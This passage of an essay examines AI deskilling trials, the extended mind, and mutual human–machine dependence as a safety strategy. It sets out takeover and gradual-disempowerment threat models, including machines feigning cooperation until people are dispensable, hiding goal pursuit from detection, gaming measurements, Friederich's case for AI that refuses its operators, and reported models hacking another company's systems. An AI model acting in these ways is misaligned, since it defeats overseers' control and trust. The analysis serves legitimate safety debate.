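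A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then to 36.3 per cent without it. Once the researchers had allowed for differences between patients, detection rates in the first and last periods were almost the same.

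The Norwegian trial was not randomised either. All the doctors went through the periods in the same order, and some of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last period. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Even so, if the two ways of counting growths are comparable, the Norwegian figures for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, though they don't rule out a smaller one.

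Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish result may therefore reflect a habit of waiting for the software to point things out, which fades once the software is gone. If so, the doctors' reliance on AI was partly reversible. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unassisted detection did not decline after a clinic adopted AI, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But doctors can improve over three years for many other reasons, which might hide a loss of skill from using AI.

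Randomised trials are much better at showing cause, because participants are assigned to use the AI at random. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior programmers a task that used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant, and everyone took a quiz minutes later. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

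These programmers had failed to gain a skill rather than lost one, since nobody in either group knew Trio beforehand. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes this from the deskilling of experts who stop practising. Never-skilling may be more serious for the necessity claim. A rusty expert can recover with practice and can teach others, but if a whole generation never learned to find errors in code, its members would eventually have nobody to learn from.

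Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested a more familiar skill, arithmetic with fractions. People in the AI group could ask a chatbot for help with the first 12 problems, then lost access without warning for the last three. They solved 57 per cent of those three, against 74 per cent in the group that never had the chatbot, and they skipped more of them. But the comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed people who were bad at fractions from the group without AI, while similar people in the AI group could stay in by copying answers.

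They fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone beforehand. Among the 585 people they kept, the AI group solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the others 77 per cent, so the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A loss of 6 points after about 15 minutes is still worrying if it builds up with use, but the experiment could not show whether it does.

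Other people have done no worse without AI after using it, and some have done slightly better. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 Argentine adults to diagnose a business problem and reply to an email from their boss, with or without AI. Everyone then answered questions about the problem unaided. People who had used AI did no worse than the others, and those with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 of a standard deviation.

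The results may differ because Cruces and colleagues paid people according to how well they did, while Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same and told them wrong answers carried no penalty. The tests also measured different things. The Argentine questions were about the problem people had just worked on, so a good score shows they had understood it, not that they could solve another one.

How people use the AI also seems to matter. In the programming trial, those who asked the assistant to explain things scored 65 per cent or more on average, and those who left the work to it scored below 40. People who asked the chatbot for hints about fractions also did better than people who asked for answers. But the participants chose how to use the AI, and the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. A trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students gives better evidence,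 because Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the type of AI too. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot later did 17 per cent worse in an exam than students who practised without AI. A version designed to give hints largely removed the harm, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) recounts.

The randomised trials show that AI can cause people to learn less or perform worse soon afterwards, and that better design can prevent much of this. None of them shows that people lose a skill permanently. The colonoscopy studies cover months of real work but cannot isolate the effect of AI. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a study that would isolate this effect over months of real work. An organisation would introduce an AI tool to its teams in random order, and researchers would test people's unassisted work as the tool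 spread. They could also give randomly chosen teams extra training to see whether it made up for the lost practice.

### Why wide use does not show dependence

About a third of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union used generative AI in 2025, but only about 15 per cent used it for work, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. About a fifth of EU firms with ten or more employees used some kind of AI, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. Most people and firms were therefore still managing without using it themselves.

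Other surveys give much higher figures than Eurostat's. A Microsoft survey in 2024 suggested that three-quarters of knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, already used AI. In September 2025 the company AI Resume Builder found that 58 per cent of 1,295 firms required at least some employees to use it. Both companies sell AI products, and they surveyed different groups of people than Eurostat did. In October 2025, 42 per cent of tech workers told the consulting firm Section that their manager expected them to use AI in their daily work.

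Dependence is about what happens when the AI is gone, and none of these figures measures that. Inzerillo told reporters that "basically 100%" of Salesforce's employees use AI in some capacity, but they have to request holidays through an AI agent, so the figure is little evidence of whether they need AI for their work. Usage figures also can't show whether people are learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that they mostly record people applying skills they already have, not whether newcomers are acquiring any.

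Low use does not show independence either. Albert Heijn's customers found empty shelves when its distribution software stopped working, though few of them had ever used it. Similarly, someone who never uses a chatbot may have a bank, a doctor and an employer that use one.

Taking the AI away is more informative. Oh and colleagues studied ten South Koreans who went without chatbots for four days. They worked more slowly, put off some tasks and accepted rougher writing, though some also said the work felt more like their own. One compared it to living without a dishwasher, which is inconvenient but manageable. But an undergraduate said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. She seems to have been closer to real dependence than the others. Because the study relied on what a few volunteers reported, it can show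 that both reactions occur but not how common either is.

Some programmers now refuse to work without AI even for pay. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to repeat its early-2025 trial by randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. More developers declined this time, and 30 to 50 per cent of those it surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. The developers who did take part typically had ten years' experience, so many of them must have programmed for years without AI, but they no longer wanted to. One compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. This shows a strong preference for AI, but the developers could probably still program without it.

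A larger, accidental test began in Italy when a regulator's order made ChatGPT unavailable there in April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of the Italian programmers' work within a short period, according to *Beyond Code* (2025). Less experienced programmers produced more and better work during the ban, as *AI and jobs* (2025) also reports. This is good evidence that programmers in Italy did not depend on ChatGPT in 2023, though some could have got round the ban. Programmers now hand much longer pieces of work to much better systems, so the study is weak evidence about dependence today.

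### Whether a tool can be part of the thinker

All these tests assume that a person's real ability is what remains when the AI is taken away. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a reason to doubt this in their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind". They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Another visitor remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for her. On their view, if she believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, then he believed it before he looked it up, and the notebook is part of his mind.

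They thought an object counts as part of someone's mind only under certain conditions, which Otto's notebook meets. He always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts what it contains without checking, and accepted the information when he wrote it down. On this view, taking the notebook away damages Otto, much as a brain injury would damage the other visitor, rather than revealing how little he knows. A defender of AI could similarly object that the final problems in the fractions experiments tested people with part of their minds missing.

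The argument works better for some uses of AI than for others. A person who has kept notes in an AI system for years might be quite like Otto. Someone who asks a chatbot to solve a fraction problem has not accepted the answer before and may not understand it. Otto's notebook counts as part of him partly because he trusts it without checking, but a sensible user checks a chatbot's answers because chatbots make mistakes. The programmers who left the work to the assistant came closest to trusting it as Otto trusts his notebook, and they learned the least.

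A more serious objection is that Otto owns his notebook, while an AI service belongs to a company that can withdraw it. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2004 that tools for thinking often sit in shared spaces where other people can tamper with them, so their users need a vigilance that they don't need with their own memories. The company that runs a commercial AI already has the access it needs to change it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT at once, including GPT-4o, which some users were very attached to. After users protested, it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

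A company may also want something different from its user. Timms and Spurrett (2023) use the term "hostile scaffolding" for aids that change how people think in order to serve someone else at their expense. One of their examples is gambling machines. An AI that slightly favoured its owner's products when helping people decide what to buy would also fit the term, and users might find the bias very hard to notice.

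This objection does not refute Clark and Chalmers, because other people can also alter a brain, with drugs or propaganda, and it remains part of the person. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If they are right, a company that changes its model overnight may be doing something worse than changing a product. But the objection shows that a tool can be part of a person's thinking without being under that person's control, so the extended mind offers little comfort to anyone worried about personal autonomy.

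Hayles describes people and computers as partners in thinking, a view she repeats in *The end of being human*, but this leaves the same question of control open. A user could partly resolve it by running an AI model on her own computer and keeping her own records, which she could move to another model. She would then be in nearly the same position as Otto. No company could change her model without asking, though she might still forget how to do the work herself.

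## Mutual dependence as a safety strategy

Some people hope that mutual dependence could protect us from machines that become smarter than we are. A baker has a good reason not to poison his customers, because he lives on what they pay him, and machines that needed people would have a similar reason not to harm them. How well this could protect us depends on how much the machines need people and how long that need lasts.

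### What the machines would lose

A rough formula captures the argument:

human leverage = value with cooperation − (value without it − cost of conflict)

Each value is what an outcome is worth to the machines. The bracket is what they would have left if they stopped cooperating with people, after subtracting the losses from the conflict. Leverage is how much more they would have by cooperating, which is also the most they could sensibly give up to keep people willing to cooperate. The figures in this table are invented.

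| | Value with cooperation | Value without it | Cost of conflict | Human leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines need a lot of human work | 100 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Machines replace more of that work | 100 | 95 | 20 | 25 |
| Conflict also becomes free | 100 | 95 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the machines have to give up 30 to feed, house and otherwise accommodate people. In the first row, they do better by cooperating, which leaves them with 70 instead of 40. In the second row, cooperating still leaves them with 70, but breaking with people leaves them with 75. People have then lost their protection, even though nobody has become more hostile and human work still has some value.

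The formula assumes a machine side that compares these totals and acts on the result. No such side exists at present, since AI systems do not negotiate as a bloc and the companies that own them do any bargaining. The formula also treats people as a single side. Under it, machines that needed only 50,000 chip engineers and power-station workers would have no reason to look after anyone else.

### Tang and plex

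Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, thinks a deeper union between humans and machines might last where a relationship based only on usefulness would not. In 2025 she discussed the idea with plex, a pseudonymous alignment researcher who expects it to fail.

Tang accepts that ordinary symbiosis tends to end with one agent in charge, because an agent that always wants more beats one that settles for enough. She hopes symbiogenesis is more stable, since the larger agent absorbs the smaller ones and then represents them. Her example is the mitochondrion, which she says still has agency in some sense. plex replies that larger agents that cut human input out of their decisions would beat those that kept it, leaving people as an unnecessary appendage. plex thinks anyone alive today would find the result horrifying even if nobody had died.

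This reply rests on an idea called convergent consequentialism. An agent that chooses actions for their consequences can get more of almost anything it wants by first becoming better at steering events. Agents with different goals therefore tend to want more influence, and each gain makes the next one easier. If some agents in a mixed population are far better than people at steering events, people gradually lose the ability to keep their place.

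Plex and Tang applied the argument to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which enormously intelligent AIs called Minds run spaceships and like having people aboard. If the Minds competed for power, plex said, those that devoted fewer resources to their passengers would slowly win. A rule that every ship must carry 100,000 conscious humans would not help much, because each Mind would do the minimum needed to comply. Tang compared this to requiring every good citizen to keep a garden and finding that some of the plants are plastic.

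The example is a serious problem for any plan to keep people necessary, because a law can much more easily require people to be present than make them matter. But the argument holds only if nobody polices the competition. plex considers the Culture a reasonably successful utopia because its Minds would unite against any Mind that turned nasty. The passengers' safety there depends on enforced shared values and has little to do with their usefulness.

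Tang wants to build the referee from the bottom up. People would first learn to align the recommendation systems they already have, which she calls parasitic, and then use them to help communities coordinate. Each community would then create AI stewards, which she calls "Kamis", to care only for that community. A steward would serve the relationships between people, as a team coach does, rather than simply carry out one person's wishes. People would keep their different preferences and negotiate an arrangement they could all live with. Neighbouring communities would settle their disputes the same way.

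plex liked every step except the last. A powerful system that can partly shape itself gains by thinking more clearly and acquiring more influence, so plex doubts that a steward with a small, fixed remit would keep to it. plex also worried that many local arrangements might each look good to the people in them while the whole system drifted somewhere terrible.

Tang and plex disagree most sharply about money. Tang thinks that bounded, steerable systems could give investors better returns, and that building unbounded ones would come to look as irresponsible as manufacturing Freon, the refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. plex thinks that the fewer limits a company puts on its AI, the more it will earn, and says that manufacturers gave up Freon because they had decent replacements. Tang answers that the replacements were not ready at scale when governments agreed to phase out Freon, and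 that the deadline forced companies to develop them.

Tang seems to be right about the history, but violations of the ban were easier to detect than violations of rules on AI would be, because the banned gases collect in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that somebody was making one of them again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. plex argues that hiding how far an AI system has gone towards the unrestrained pursuit of its goals is much easier than detecting it.

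Tang and plex would also accept different evidence. Tang looks to working examples, such as communities whose recommendation systems reduce polarisation, and to simulations in which "Clips" try to turn everything into paperclips while "Cogs" defend against them. plex would find such results useful but not sufficient, because a system that knows it can defeat its overseers may behave unlike any toy version. Local dashboards might also keep showing good results after an AI had learned only to satisfy the measurements. plex wants a theory that explains why each generation of AI would keep the good aims of the generation that built it, which is reasonable, though such a theory may not arrive in time. It would be easier to check whether firms with tightly limited systems keep earning more than their rivals, which would count against plex's view.

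Neither of them thinks people should move on to much stronger systems until they can align the ones that recommend videos. Both would call it a success if a well-coordinated humanity found the next step unsafe and did not take it. Safety through this kind of restraint would not require machines to depend on people.

### An AI that refuses its owner

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2023 that liberal democracies should aim for symbiosis with advanced AI rather than alignment with its operators' wishes. He thinks an obedient superhuman AI would give its operators more power than any existing weapon or police force, and that someone would eventually abuse it. Disobedient AI might stop being a danger once engineers learned how to prevent disobedience, but the risk of abuse would remain for as long as obedient AI existed.

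He would therefore give AI some goals of its own, including resisting anyone who tried to take it over. He compares such an AI to a constitutional court and to universities, whose academic freedom makes them hard for the powerful to control. In return for its help, he says, people would freely go along with most of its preferences, which might concern the rules of markets or whether people cluster in big cities.

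One reader objected that a superintelligent system with its own aims would keep finding better ways to pursue them without people, so the symbiosis would not last. Friederich had also suggested that AI would have less reason to hide its aims if developers did not demand complete obedience, much as children in less punitive schools lie less. The reader replied that developers might know a system was unaligned without knowing how badly. Friederich said he was very sympathetic to these remarks.

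The first objection seems right to me as applied to the formula, because nothing in the proposal limits what the machines could achieve alone.

Only the AI's regard for human rights would protect people, and its designers would need to build that in. Many people would call this alignment with a constitution, and Friederich allows for this broader use of "alignment". It is also doubtful how freely people could disagree with an AI about cities if nobody could overrule it. Friederich has since come to think that AI development may have to slow radically for the transition to go well.

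### Leaving the steering to people

Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus took the opposite approach in 2023 with "cyborgism", in which the human supplies all the goals. They proposed using raw language models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Such a model continues a text in any plausible direction and has no lasting goal of its own. The user needs no implant and works through a tool called Loom, which shows several continuations at once. The user picks one, prunes the rest and branches again. Kees and janus hoped cyborgism would help researchers get as much alignment work as possible out of AI before it became dangerous.

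In their description, "the human is the only one steering", but several readers doubted this. One, who liked the proposal, called the claim false unless qualified, because the model also steers inside each continuation. Another said nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control over the cyborg they become part of. A third, who had used a similar method, described losing any sense of a barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text.

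A rough calculation supports the doubters. janus worked with up to a dozen continuations at a time, and picking one out of 12 conveys at most about 3.6 bits of information. At roughly one bit per character, a 300-character continuation contains about 300 bits, so the person supplies little more than 1 per cent of the information. A small share can still be decisive, as a juror's vote is, but a juror does not usually get the evidence, the charges and the possible verdicts from the same source. janus reports being able to steer a story anywhere without writing a word, but also reports having neither chosen nor anticipated the premises of the story that described Loom before it existed.

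Kees and janus acknowledged another weakness. A missile that corrects its own course is more accurate than one that a person can only aim, so people who want a more useful tool tend to move the steering into it. They also expected a strong temptation to record people's choices and train a system to choose for itself, so the human half of a cyborg might help make itself unnecessary.

*Society with AI Symbionts*, from the Japanese research laboratory Sony CSL, describes a design that gives the AI much more freedom. Each person is the "Host" of an AI that reflects their knowledge and values. The AI deals with other people and other AIs in an "Expansion Loop", working quickly and in several places at once. It then brings the results back in a "Feedback Loop", at a pace the Host can follow, and the Host's responses reshape it. This is meant to keep the Host involved without slowing the AI down.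 The demonstrations so far are modest. At Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo, AI versions of the staff answer visitors' questions and pass the visitors' opinions on to the staff they imitate.

Sony CSL lists synchronising the two loops as work in progress and leaves open which Host should be responsible for what a symbiont does. The difficulty is that if ten copies of a woman's symbiont each talk to people for eight hours, she would need ten working days to listen to it all, so she will get a summary. Her reaction can change what the copies do the next day, but they may already have made promises in her name.

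### Losing influence without a revolt

In all these proposals, somebody could break the relationship. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people might lose their influence without such a break. Voting and consumer choice give people some explicit control over institutions, but institutions also serve people because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, firms need workers, and a culture needs living people to pass it on. States that live on oil revenue illustrate the risk, since a government that does not need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them.

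If AI does more of the work, this need shrinks in many institutions at about the same time. The 60 in the formula can rise to 95 without any machine rebelling or bargaining, through many sensible purchases by people who want cheaper accounting or faster clerical work. In *Position*, the peer-reviewed version, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the losses could reinforce one another, because economic power shapes culture and politics, which also affect the economy. They think the result could be effectively irreversible.

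Closer integration may therefore speed up the loss it was meant to prevent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with human–AI teams before they compete with AI acting alone. These teams could take over economically and culturally important work if they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. A cyborg or a Host with a symbiont would be such a team. The paper treats following an AI's advice as disempowering only in some cases, such as when it leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really their own.

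The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. It accepts that people would stop earning wages but points out that some of them would still own the capital. Those owners would receive the income, AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings at more than 50 per cent. People with money would also still decide which films and ideas sold. The leaders of a few powerful states and companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were losing control, and they would be few enough to coordinate. The notes therefore predict an extreme concentration of power among humans. They rate the disempowerment of everyone, with alignment solved, as about ten times less likely than such a concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

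This is a good reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose power. It offers little to people without shares, as the notes more or less concede. Shares also protect their owners only while courts and police enforce ownership, and the state would need its citizens less than before. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* describes this habit of passing the problem from the economy to the state, then to culture, and back to the economy. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all three institutions are coming to rely less on people.

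Part of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. According to a response defending the original paper, AI that does what its developer wants and approves of would not prevent gradual disempowerment. AI that did what humanity as a whole would want on reflection might prevent it, but that is a much higher standard.

The economist Tyler Cowen objected that a single person already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, with or without AI, and yet societies hardly ever unite in this way. His objection has some force, since most societies look after babies well even though babies produce nothing and cannot strike. But the adults who look after them were once babies themselves and usually love their own children. Bargaining power matters most where there is no such affection, and nobody can yet promise that a machine, or an institution made up largely of machines,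 would have it.

Later work has not produced a remedy. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the diagnosis and knows of no good solution. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the protection would have to come after AI's release, from managing how society absorbs it and making sure that people who lose their work have enough to live on. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios assume, openly or not, that AI keeps improving without interruption. If progress stalled while machines still needed a lot of human work, people's leverage could stop falling.

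### How much AI still needs people

AI's need for people has fallen fast in one kind of work, AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a measure of how much of its AI research Claude does. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction in more than 90 per cent of the work. It did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

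These figures need some caution. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and used Claude models to investigate how the tasks were carried out and rate the level of automation. A model may misjudge work done by another copy of itself. The measure also covers only one company, whose staff are unusually keen on AI and do most of their work on computers.

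Machines depend on people less for supervision than for repairs. Around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Staff presumably also look at the results of the agents they direct. But people supervise mainly because the company wants them to. The agents might keep working without supervision, whereas a data centre with a failed transformer cannot run until somebody replaces the transformer.

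The percentages also cannot go straight into the formula. If machines can do nine of a job's ten steps and the tenth is essential, people keep nearly all their leverage until machines learn that step, and then lose it at once. If the tenth step only improves the quality of the work, people may have lost most of their leverage already. A figure of 26 or 90 per cent is compatible with either case, and someone who waited for it to reach 100 might get very little warning.

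For now the essential steps are mostly physical. People mine the copper, build the power stations and run the chip factories, where a single advanced lithography machine has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. No AI system can keep that chain going alone. This gives people as a whole a great deal of leverage in 2026, though the workers who hold it have no plan to use it together. The leverage might also provide less safety than it seems to, because machines that did bargain with people, and expected to need them less later, would have good reason to cooperate until then.

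### Who would keep the dependence going

Designers could try to preserve people's leverage by preventing machines from doing certain work, or by making a break more damaging. In the second row of the table, the cost of conflict would have to rise from 20 to 55 to restore leverage of 60. A reliable way to shut down data centres might achieve this, but only in a society that could manage without them.

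Rules that preserve a need for people have a mixed record. In 1937 American railways agreed to keep firemen on diesel locomotives, although diesels have no fire to stoke. The job lasted until the 1960s, when arbitrators allowed the railways to abolish most of these posts. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949. Competition probably explains much of the difference. The railways were losing traffic to lorries, whereas a filling station in New Jersey competes mostly with others that obey the same rule. A rule about AI would have to cover nearly every serious competitor to last as well as New Jersey's. Even then, it might keep people in their jobs without giving them much control over what AI does.

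Dependence also gives the dependent side a reason to escape. Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021, and many German politicians had believed that such trade made war less likely because both sides needed it. Trade may well have prevented other wars, but Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. By 2023 its share of EU gas imports had fallen to about 15 per cent. The two sides had built up their gas trade over decades, laying pipelines to carry it, and they undid most of it in about two years.

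AI companies are the obvious first enforcers, because they decide what their systems may do. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees' access. The evaluators could report that people were losing control, but they would have no power to make the company depend on people. Ghaffary also reports that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so companies sometimes accept a setback. But a pause after a break-in is easier to justify to investors than a permanent rule that keeps staff in jobs a machine could do.

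Governments could bind all the companies in their territory, but in September 2026 US President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. A more willing government would still have a conflict of interest, since AI that replaces soldiers and officials also makes the government less dependent on its citizens. A single country that kept its people necessary might also fall behind others that did not, so the rule would probably need a treaty, with inspectors who could tell whether people were making decisions or only signing them.

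The inspectors would need something to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people's control may shrink too subtly for anyone to notice before it is gone, and says that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework, even for military AI. It suggests monitoring systems over long periods to catch the decline early. Kulveit and colleagues want research on how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and on how to find the point beyond which that influence is hard to recover. Anthropic's index measures who does the work, which is easier to observe than who could still stop it.
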